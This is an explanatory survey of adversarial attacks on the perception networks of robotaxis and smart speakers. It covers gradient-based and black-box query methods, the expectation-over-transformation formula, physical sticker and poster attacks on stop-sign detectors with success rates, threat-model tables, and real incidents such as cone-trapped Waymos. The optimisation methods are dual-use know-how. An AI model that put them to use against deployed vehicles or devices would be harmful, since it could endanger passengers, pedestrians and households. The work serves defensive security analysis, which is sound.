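# Misleading machine perception in consumer devices and self-driving vehicles: how it can be done and why protection is hard

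## What it means for a machine to perceive something that is not there

Machine perception is the automatic conversion of sensor readings, such as camera images or recorded sound, into a description a device can act on. Deep neural networks do most of this conversion in self-driving cars, phones, smart speakers and consumer drones. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples. These networks are accurate on ordinary inputs, but a person can make a network detect an object, road sign or spoken command that is not there, or miss one that is, by deliberately altering the input, often too slightly for people to notice.

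Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the pictures its customers upload, gave a photograph of skiers labels such as "skiing" and "ski". Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, altered the photograph so that people still recognise the same skiers but the service returned "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. The results printed in the paper contain no label for skiing. The researchers had no access to the inside of Google's system. They sent it pictures and used the scores it returned to adjust the photograph.

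### What "hallucination" meant in 2018

Simonite (2018), in *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, presented the example of the skiers in the magazine Wired and called the danger "sabotage by hallucination", using "hallucination" to refer to inputs that somebody had deliberately altered. The article's other examples were stop signs made invisible to software and a recording that sounds harmless to people but a speech recogniser transcribes as "OK Google browse to evil dot com". Three researchers' claim to have broken seven of eleven newly accepted defences prompted the article.

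Most people now know the word "hallucination" from chatbots, where it means that a language model "starts to make up stuff", in the words of Jevin West, a professor quoted by ABC 17 News. This can happen without any tampering, because a chatbot produces likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation may be false.

Detectors also make errors when nobody is attacking them. One may mistake a cyclist printed on the back of a van for a real cyclist. The linguistics blog Language Log, responding to Simonite in *AI hallucinations* (2018), pointed out that his article was about deliberate attacks, whereas Google's translation software was turning random strings of vowels into more or less sensible sentences without any attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had reported something similar in images. The researchers fed 10,000 images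 of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and in 98.35% of cases the network gave more than half of its confidence to some digit.

The difference between provoked and unprovoked errors matters when testing a system. Unprovoked errors occur at some rate in ordinary use, so a company can estimate that rate by driving enough ordinary kilometres. An attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, and these may be so unusual that no amount of ordinary driving would include one. A low error rate on the road is therefore very little evidence that a system can withstand attacks.

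Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". Louise Matsakis, in a later Wired article that MIT News quotes, wrote of misled algorithms that "they're not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't". She was reporting on an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole collection now looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time when they had picked the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same other class. Guessing would give 10%. The second figure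 is more telling because the visible content of those training pictures pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The faint alterations must have carried patterns that also go with the classes in ordinary photographs.

The same paper allows that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion, and the philosopher Buckner asks whether such features are proper objects of scientific study or just processing artefacts of the networks. The objection to the word "hallucination" is fair, but a car that brakes for an absent pedestrian brakes just as hard if the pattern that triggered it was real.

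### From sensor to action

A device's perception pipeline passes sensor data through a neural network and then tracking to produce the description of the scene that the device acts on. Designs differ between manufacturers, so this section describes the general scheme.

A car's sensors are cameras, often together with radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A camera takes many pictures a second, and the computer receives each one as a grid of numbers. A neural network processes the grid and returns a list of candidates, each with a box around part of the picture, a class such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. Software then discards candidates that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. A tracker links the remaining boxes from one picture to the next and estimates each object's position and speed. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections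 before they confirm an object, and keep a confirmed object for a short time after its detections stop. The planning software then receives the list of objects and decides whether to brake, steer or carry on.

A smart speaker follows the same order with sound. The microphone records continuously, and a small network on the device scores each short stretch of sound for the wake word, the name that activates the assistant. When the score passes a threshold, the speaker sends the sound that follows to a larger network, often on the company's servers, which turns it into text. Another program matches the text to a command, and the assistant plays a song, places an order or unlocks a door. As the nearest equivalent to object tracking, many designs require the wake-word score to stay high over several successive stretches of sound, or a second network to confirm the wake word.

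A classifier's confidence score looks like a probability of being right, but it isn't one. Many classifiers end in a "softmax" layer, a calculation that converts raw outputs into percentages adding up to 100. Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that such a layer "does not allow the model to refuse to make a prediction". One label must score highest, even for an input unlike anything in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues misled one of their digit-recognition networks, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so a safety check that flagged only low-confidence answers would have missed nearly all of those errors.

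Setting the threshold means trading false detections against missed ones. In the comments on the Language Log post, a reader who said she worked on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, wrote that background gibberish sometimes triggers an odd response (nobody has verified her identity). She thought this was better than risking ignoring a user whose command Siri had not completely understood. Driver-assistance systems require the same tradeoff, but both kinds of error have worse consequences.

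The skier picture entered this chain as a digital file. An attacker targeting a car or a smart speaker will more often need a physical attack, carried out on the scene or the sensor. The pipeline then partly helps the defender, because a change has to survive distance, lighting and the camera's processing. In audio, according to Communications of the ACM, microphones and loudspeakers filter out high frequencies, which makes some attacks more feasible than others.

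### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Battista Biggio and colleagues published related attacks at about the same time. Szegedy's team searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. In one series, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", including one of a yellow school bus.

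The definition takes a little notation. Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers; for a picture these are the brightness values of each pixel in each colour. Let y be the correct answer. Let L be the loss, the quantity that engineers make as small as they can during training, and which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low score. The attacker looks for a change d that will

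maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The number ε limits how much any single value can change. If the network classifies x correctly but x + d incorrectly, then x + d is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as "dog", instead minimises L(x + d, t) within the same limit.

The limit is meant to ensure that the picture still shows what it showed before. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that lies very close to a real one. There are several ways to measure closeness. Szegedy and colleagues measured the overall size of the change across the whole picture. For a patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern confined to one area, the natural limit is on the size of that area, and the attacker may change the pixels inside it by any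 amount. A manufacturer's claim that its network resists adversarial examples is therefore meaningful only if the manufacturer specifies the kind and size of change.

Attackers use the gradient to find d, because a picture contains hundreds of thousands of values, too many to search by trial and error. During training, a standard calculation gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small adjustment would lower the loss. The same calculation, applied to the input with the weights held fixed, gives the direction in which a small adjustment to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by ε in that direction. Goodfellow's team called this the fast gradient sign method and wrote it as d = ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL lists how sensitive the loss is to each pixel value and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Stronger attacks take many smaller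 steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing the result back within the limit whenever it goes over.

Changing each pixel by only one or two per cent can make a detector report an object that is not there, because the small changes add up. A very simple detector might multiply each of 10,000 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and report a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose a picture of an empty street scores −0.5, and an attacker can change each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, so 10,000 of them add 1.0. This raises the score to +0.5, and the detector reports a stop sign on the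 empty street.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, about half of the contributions are +0.0001 and half are −0.0001, and they nearly cancel. Their sum is typically about the square root of 10,000 times 0.0001, or 0.01, in either direction. The score ends up near −0.49 or −0.51, and the classification does not change. Every pixel has changed by as much as before, but the effect is a hundredth as large. This difference grows with the size of the picture. The image classifier that Ilyas, Engstrom and their colleagues used for their laboratory tests takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. With the same weights and the same small change to each value, the aligned alteration would move the score by almost 27 and the random one by about 0.05.

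Real networks show the same contrast. In one of the small digit networks that Szegedy's team trained, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused errors on every picture, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused none. A supplier who reports that a camera system copes well with noise, rain or a dirty lens has run useful tests, but those tests don't measure how well the system resists adversarial changes.

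The example is simplified, because deep networks are not single sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave less like a single sum in the gradient's direction than in random directions. The example shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but researchers still disagree about why trained networks are so vulnerable to such changes.

### What attackers know, and what they want

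Calculating the gradient requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and the network's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the network's outputs, or to nothing at all. Keeping the weights secret is not enough to prevent attacks, as the skiers example shows. An attacker can still estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and measuring how the score changes.

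Secrecy makes an attack take more queries. Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more by trying to make a standard image classifier give a randomly chosen wrong answer for each picture. When the classifier returned all its scores, the attack succeeded for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, the attack still worked for 90% of pictures, but it took 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the scores. The lowest rate the paper quotes for one commercial service, beyond its free allowance, is $2.40 per thousand queries, so 2.7 million would cost about $6,500. That is enough to deter a prankster but hardly a determined criminal, and limiting the number of queries per customer would deter attacks more than the price does.

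Attackers who cannot query the target at all can still train or download a network of their own, make adversarial examples for it and hope that these also mislead the target, which is called transfer. Szegedy's team noticed it from the start: among their digit networks, examples made for one misled another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. Transfer is harder when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues describe another group's attack on the commercial service Clarifai, in which only 18% of examples made for a specific wrong answer carried over. These are poor odds for a single attempt, but better for an attacker who can prepare fifty examples and needs only one to work.

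The goal of an appearing attack is to make a system report an object, sign or command that is not there, and that of a hiding attack is to make it miss something that is there. The "evil dot com" recording is an appearing attack, and the invisible stop signs are hiding attacks. Some attacks do both. In a University of Michigan experiment described in Communications of the ACM, coloured stickers on a stop sign made a network miss it and report a 45 mph speed-limit sign instead.

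To make a phantom pedestrian appear, an attacker has to raise a score above the threshold and keep it there until the tracker confirms the object, while hiding a real pedestrian means keeping the score below the threshold for as long as the car needs to respond to that person. Engineers can reduce phantom braking by raising the threshold or by making the tracker wait for more pictures before it confirms an object. Either change makes phantoms harder to create, but it also makes real people in the road easier to hide.

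## Who would attack, and what has happened so far

Whether engineers should worry more about phantom objects or hidden ones depends on who might attack the system and why. A protester who wants a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) to stand still needs very different methods from someone who wants it to hit a pedestrian. Security engineers therefore start by writing down a threat model: who the attacker is, what they want, how much they know about the network, how close they have to get, what the attack costs, and whether people nearby would notice.

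### The threat to a robotaxi and a smart speaker

Attackers may want to cause a crash, stop the device from working, give it an unwanted command, or avoid being recognized by it. The entries below are rough estimates, and a company protecting a particular product would replace them with its own.

| Target and aim | Likely attacker | Knowledge of the network | Physical reach | Cost | Would people notice? |
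|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi: stoppage | Protester, rival driver, robber, prankster | None | Beside or in front of the car | A traffic cone, or nothing | Yes, and the car's cameras record it |
| Robotaxi: crash | Somebody who wants to hurt a passenger, another road user or the company | None to remove a sign; the weights or a similar network to design a subtle pattern | Roadside, ahead of the car | Almost nothing for a missing sign; skilled work and testing for a pattern | A missing sign, fairly soon; a subtle pattern, perhaps not |
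| Robotaxi: unwanted command, such as an order to stay out of a street | Resident, prankster | None for an ordinary sign | Roadside | Low | Usually |
| Robotaxi: evasion of its cameras | Vandal | None | Beside the car | A mask | Yes, but not who it is |
| Smart speaker: unwanted command | Burglar, fraudster, advertiser, prankster | None to speak the command; access to the network or many trials to disguise it | Within earshot, or anywhere through a broadcast | Nothing to speak; skilled work to disguise | Anyone at home, unless the attacker disguises the command and the speaker gives no reply |
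| Smart speaker: stoppage | Visitor, member of the household | None | In the room | Nothing | Yes, when somebody next uses it |
| Smart speaker: evasion of voice recognition by passing as the owner | Fraudster, member of the household | None for an imitation or a recording | Within earshot | Low | Anyone at home |

A command that makes a smart speaker unlock the front door may be as dangerous to the people inside as a car crash. In every row of the table, the cheapest method requires no knowledge of the neural network. Attackers need expertise mainly when they want to go unnoticed.

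Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by what they can present to the system. The most restricted attacker receives a picture or recording that somebody else chose and may change it only in ways people cannot detect. A second kind may change it in any way that preserves its content. A third may create any input that looks ordinary, and a fourth any input that carries particular content, such as the advertisement in a spam email. The least restricted attacker can present anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. The limit ε in the usual definition of an adversarial example is an attempt to describe such changes. A supplier who shows that a network resists them has therefore tested it against an attacker under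 a restriction that real attackers have little reason to accept.

A smart speaker may face different kinds of attacker during a day. When people are at home, a malicious command has to sound like something harmless, but when the house is empty, an attacker can shout it through the letterbox. Gilmer and colleagues add that if the speaker confirms commands aloud, its reply will reveal the attack, so disguising the command achieves little.

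A carmaker normally releases a network before attackers look for its weaknesses, so it has to prepare for attacks that nobody has made yet. But if an attacker keeps using one method, the carmaker can collect examples of it and train the next version of the network on them.

### Real cones and real commands

Simonite wrote in Wired in March 2018 that researchers had demonstrated such attacks only in the laboratory and that nobody had observed them "on streets or in homes". People have interfered with cars and speakers many times since. Most of these cases don't contradict him, because people either exploited the device's response to a scene it perceived correctly or damaged the device.

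In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services in San Francisco. A car that stopped because of the cone was responding to a real object, so a more accurate network would have stopped too.

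The longest series of cases is from Denver, where Waymo began carrying passengers in September 2026. Police believe that one man repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymo cars, placed cones around them so that they could not leave, and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, citing the local news site Denverite, reports that a Waymo investigator told a detective the company had "approximately 30 recorded incidents" with the same suspect. Waymo took the cars out of service for cleaning, which has cost about $2,000 so far, or less than $70 per incident if that figure covers all thirty. A passenger who sat through one attack told the New York Times that he was "more shocked than scared", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

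A Denver deputy district attorney called this a civil matter, and a spokesman for the office told the Denver Post that "because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed". The office has since begun collecting evidence of possible damage and is looking for a legal way to stop the man, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). Prosecutors had still not charged him by 3 December, the date of Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

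Prosecutors did bring charges in a case with obvious damage. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists four counts of vandalism against a man who allegedly put a cone on a Waymo's roof sensors in July 2025. Over the following weeks, he allegedly damaged the tyres, a mirror and a sensor on other Waymos, and stamped on a windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside. In Denver, at least, someone who traps a robotaxi without damaging it may face no criminal penalty, so a company cannot count on the law to deter people from trapping its cars.

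A cone over the roof sensors also differs technically from a cone in the road, because it blocks the car's view. Tangermann says cones work both because the cars treat them as marking no-go zones and because the cones obstruct the cameras. These are separate engineering problems, since software can check for a blocked camera and call for help, but the car is supposed to stop at a cone in the road.

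The cause is less clear in a case from Atlanta in 2026, where up to 50 empty Waymos an hour were driving into a dead-end street and turning round. After complaining to the company and the state without result, residents put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance, hoping the cars would treat it as an obstruction and stay away. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* cites a resident who told Channel 2 Action News that eight Waymos then got stuck trying to turn round. The cars may have correctly perceived a plastic object in their way, or their software may have mistaken the toy for an official sign, in which case the residents misled it unintentionally. Waymo said it had fixed the routing, but that does not show which of these happened.

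Attackers can sometimes stop a self-driving car without even using a traffic cone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) describes how two men reportedly stopped a Waymo in San Francisco on 9 May 2026. After one of them grabbed the bumper, the car stayed still while they smashed its windows with a passenger inside, and the company's remote staff declined the passenger's request to move it. Stopping for a person is the safe response, but anyone willing to stand in front of the car can exploit it.

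Broadcasts have triggered smart speakers in a similar way, at first by accident. In January 2017 a presenter on the San Diego television station CW6 repeated a little girl's words about Alexa ordering her a dollhouse, and viewers complained that their Amazon Echo speakers had tried to order one. That April, Burger King did it on purpose, with a television advertisement that asked Google's assistant a question about the Whopper. Viewers' Google Home speakers read out the answer until Google blocked the advertisement's recording a few hours later. The speakers had recognised the words correctly but had no reliable way to check whether their owner was speaking.

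Much of the hostility to robotaxis involves no deception. A crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). That September, vandals spray-painted three in one evening, one with a passenger inside (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones*, 2024). People smashed and burned several more during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Companies have to plan for such damage, but better perception would not have prevented it.

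### False perception outside the laboratory

Attackers have made deployed systems perceive things wrongly, but the clear cases come from online services and offices. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and get past copyright-detection software by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers put up with the poor quality. Spammers put their text into images designed to get past filters. Both attacks hide content from detection software, and both were in use when Simonite wrote his article.

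The largest known theft of this kind took place in China, where a government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices for payment. Thieves obtained $77 million by stealing photographs of other people and using deepfakes (synthetic moving images) to pass the check in their names. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) lists the theft among eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Several of the other seven were academic experiments or weaknesses reported to the company concerned. The tax fraud was a crime that depended on false perception, since the system confirmed the presence of people who were not there. But the thieves imitated faces, and the account gives no sign that they optimised their images against the network.

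Whether these cases refute the 2018 statement depends on what counts as an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues use the term for any input that an attacker intentionally designs to cause a mistake, which would include the re-filmed boxing matches and the deepfakes. If the term covers only inputs optimised against a network, like the altered picture of the skiers, none of these cases qualifies. No police report, prosecutor's statement, incident record or news report described here confirms that anyone used an optimised adversarial example in a real crime, though such a crime may have happened without appearing in these sources.

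### Why attackers may not bother

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most attackers have easier means than fooling a network. Their main example is the stop sign that researchers alter so that a car's network misses it. Designing such an alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the network in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The same reasoning applies to appearing attacks, since someone who wants a car to brake for an obstacle can put one in the road.

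They also point out that a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could print a number plate that software misreads, but a person may look at the photograph afterwards and read it correctly. Mud on the plate would stop both the software and the person from reading it.

An attacker may not need to design a special input, because every network makes some mistakes on ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues call exploiting these mistakes the "test set attack". They found that users of a phone app that detects hot dogs had fooled it with everyday objects, presumably without special expertise. In their own experiment, they drew a straight line at a random angle across each handwritten digit shown to a network trained to resist small changes to such images. The median number of attempts before the network made an error was six. Many methods of hardening a network also increase its errors on ordinary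 inputs, which makes this kind of attack easier.

People who defend other kinds of systems report much the same. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, and reports that security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier paper's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. This is only indirect evidence about cars and speakers, because anybody can buy one and experiment on it at home, whereas an intruder usually cannot obtain the detector or query it freely. Attackers also don't need gradients, since they could find adversarial inputs by making random changes and keeping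 the ones that work best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

Raff and colleagues calculate when rare attacks justify a hardened network. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary network, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that hardening costs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary network succeeds and that the hardened network errs no more often under attack than otherwise. If all errors are equally costly, hardening pays only when

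z < A · p.

If the system is 95% accurate and attackers are behind 1% of inputs, the company can accept losing up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If attackers are behind one input in a million, it can accept losing only about 0.0001 points.

Errors are not equally costly in a car, though. If an error that an attacker causes costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same assumptions give

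z < r · A · p / (1 − p + r · p).

With one attack per million inputs and r = 10,000, the company can again accept a loss of about 0.94 points. Most misread signs have no consequences and a planned crash could kill somebody, so a ratio of 10,000 is quite plausible for a robotaxi, but nobody knows p, the fraction of inputs that are attacks.

### Why they might bother after all

A Belfer Center study treats the threat as much more serious, and warns that this weakness makes AI a danger to economic and military security. Its example is a slightly vandalised stop sign that an AI system mistakes for a green light. This is close to the scenario that Gilmer and colleagues consider unrealistic, and there are better reasons for concern.

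One reason to use an adversarial example is scale. All the cars in a fleet may run the same network, so a pattern that misleads one could mislead thousands, whereas a person with a traffic cone can trap only one car at a time and has to stand next to it. But an attack can reach many devices without an adversarial example, as Burger King showed when it reached smart speakers across the United States with an ordinary sentence.

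Deniability is a stronger reason to choose a less noticeable attack. Gilmer and colleagues concede that such an attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anybody discovers it. A driver or road worker will notice a fallen stop sign and report it, but may pass a sign with a few odd marks every day without reporting it. This matters to somebody planning a murder or an insurance fraud, but not to protesters, who want people to see what they are doing.

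Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about ordinary errors. He argues that the number of errors a network makes matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many networks. An attacker who wants a particular car to miss a sign at a particular junction cannot wait for a chance mistake, but an optimised pattern would produce the mistake on demand if it worked at a distance and in changing light.

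Attackers may also turn to adversarial attacks as companies fix simpler weaknesses. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening their networks now, but they expect that the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector" for companies that rely only on standard security and better models. They see a special risk for governments, banks and firms whose models other companies build into their own products. A firm that sells perception software to several carmakers belongs to the last group.

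### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Stopping a self-driving car with a traffic cone leaves a stationary car, witnesses and usually a video, but a successful hiding attack may leave no obvious evidence. If a network misses a pedestrian, the car's log won't list one, and the tracking and planning software will appear to have worked properly. An investigator would have to examine the original camera images, if the company kept them, and work out why the network failed on them. By then the attacker may have removed the pattern. A smart speaker's log is no more helpful, because an attacker's command looks like any other.

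Members of the public can report only what they see. San Francisco's online form, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, asks for the time, the place, the people and vehicles involved, and any photographs. A bystander who sees a robotaxi brake on an empty road can report that it braked, but not why. The company will probably treat the report as another unprovoked error.

If ten subtle attacks had taken place, and each independently had a 5% chance of being recognised and reported, the probability of no reports at all would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If each had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a thousand. The real chance for subtle attacks is unknown, but even obvious attacks often go unreported. Waymo recorded about 30 incidents in Denver and reported seven to the police, although its cars have cameras on every side.

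The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. A long campaign of deliberate crashes would be hard to miss, because investigators examine fatal crashes closely and an operator would probably notice if many of its cars failed at the same junction. A single case of phantom braking, or a command that a speaker carried out in an empty house, could easily go unnoticed. To find such cases, a company would have to keep the original sensor data from unexplained stops and commands and pay people to review it. For smart speakers, that would mean storing recordings from inside people's homes.

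## How vehicle cameras are misled

A company can learn little about subtle attacks from incident records, so it has to run experiments to find out how its cameras would respond to one. The earliest experiments changed a digital file just before the network processed it. A physical attack has to work from changing distances and angles as the car moves, in whatever light there is, and despite the imperfect colours of the attacker's printer.

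These variations are enough to ruin a simple attack. In the earlier example, the detector reported a stop sign on an empty street because each of 10,000 tiny changes had the same sign, positive or negative, as its weight. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers four printed pixels, so neighbouring changes with opposite signs mostly cancel. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the changes are multiplied by the wrong weights and have little more effect than random noise.

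### The claim that there was no need to worry

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered road signs posed little threat to self-driving cars. They altered photographs of stop signs to hide them from YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed the results on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to a few metres on a road. With one of their three methods, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance.

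Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln MKZ with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake, although it identified one sign as a sports ball in two pictures. They concluded that an approaching car would recognise an altered sign from most distances, and that a majority vote over successive pictures would protect it. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody could design patterns that worked from most viewpoints.

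Their evidence was weaker than the title suggests. From 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to make things worse. They had also designed each alteration for a single picture, and they acknowledged that their method wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. One kind of pattern, which they had designed against a traffic-sign classifier, even worked better on YOLO from further away. YOLO detected signs with this pattern 70% as often as unaltered ones at half a metre, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres, probably because the pattern was coarser. Distance alone therefore does not protect a camera. Each pattern works best at a certain distance, and an attacker might be able to widen the range over which it works.

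### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to do this. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises a change for its average effect over many simulated views instead of its effect in one picture. As before, let x be the original, d the change and t the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Let v be one simulated view, a calculation that converts an object's surface into the picture a camera would take of it from a particular position in a particular light. P(t | v(x + d)) is the score that the network gives to the wrong answer in that view. The attacker looks for a change d that will

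maximise E[log P(t | v(x + d))] − λ · E[D(v(x + d), v(x))].

E is the average over views drawn at random from a range that the attacker chooses. The first term is high when the network gives the wrong answer in nearly all of them. In the second term, D measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. At each step of the search, a computer draws a new batch of views, calculates the gradient for each one and changes the object in the direction of the average gradient. The calculation includes printing errors as another random variation.

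The logarithm heavily penalises views in which the attack fails. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong answer a score of 0.99 from one distance and 0.01 from four others, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from all five. An attacker who optimised for the first distance alone would choose A. The average logarithm is about −3.7 for A and −0.5 for B, so an attacker who optimised over all five distances would choose B.

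Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a standard image classifier. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in only two. It labelled a similarly altered baseball an espresso in 59% of photographs. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

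This reliability makes the attack more visible, because a pattern that has to work in more varied views generally needs larger changes. By the researchers' measure of colour difference, the changes to simulated three-dimensional objects were on average about a hundred times as large as those to flat pictures. The method also gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of views. In the simulations for the printed objects, the distance to the camera varied by only about a fifth, whereas a car that first sees a sign from 75 metres and passes it at three metres covers a 25-fold range. The turtle showed that physical attacks can work from more than one spot, but it was a small object in front of a classifier and was not tested from a passing vehicle.

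### Stop signs, classifiers and detectors

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti to make a network mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. They optimised the changes over photographs of real signs as well as simulated variations, since a simulation may leave out physical effects. They had white-box access to the two traffic-sign classifiers they attacked, both of which they had trained themselves.

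The researchers photographed the stickered sign in the laboratory from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The first classifier identified it as a 45 mph limit from every position. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it on a straight track, starting about 75 metres away and travelling at up to 20 mph. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Against the second classifier, the attack aimed to make the sign register as an 80 limit, and it succeeded from 80% of the laboratory positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames from the car. They counted a success only if the classifier had recognised the unaltered sign under the same conditions, so ordinary errors do not inflate these figures.

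The classifiers did not have to find the sign, because the researchers cropped every picture to it by hand first. When the researchers later cropped less precisely, the classifiers gave the intended wrong answer less often, in 70% and 60% of cases, but still gave some wrong answer in at least 90%. The experiment involved no production camera or braking decision, and the researchers left open whether the attack would work without knowledge of the network.

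*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team argued that cropping a picture closely and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to place its own box around the sign, and because these boxes are never exact, the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes.

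YOLO v2 shows how much harder it is to hide an object from a detector. It divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes. It detects a stop sign if any box's score for that sign is above the threshold. The attacker therefore has to bring the highest of the 1,805 scores below the threshold, and the box with the highest score may change whenever the car moves.

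This turned out to be possible within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported misleading both detectors with physical objects, though this took large, visible changes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then extended their own method by simulating changes in the sign's size and position within the scene. They tested it at distances of up to nine metres. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector failed to find the stop sign.

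| Attack and detector | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on the sign, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| The same poster, Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |

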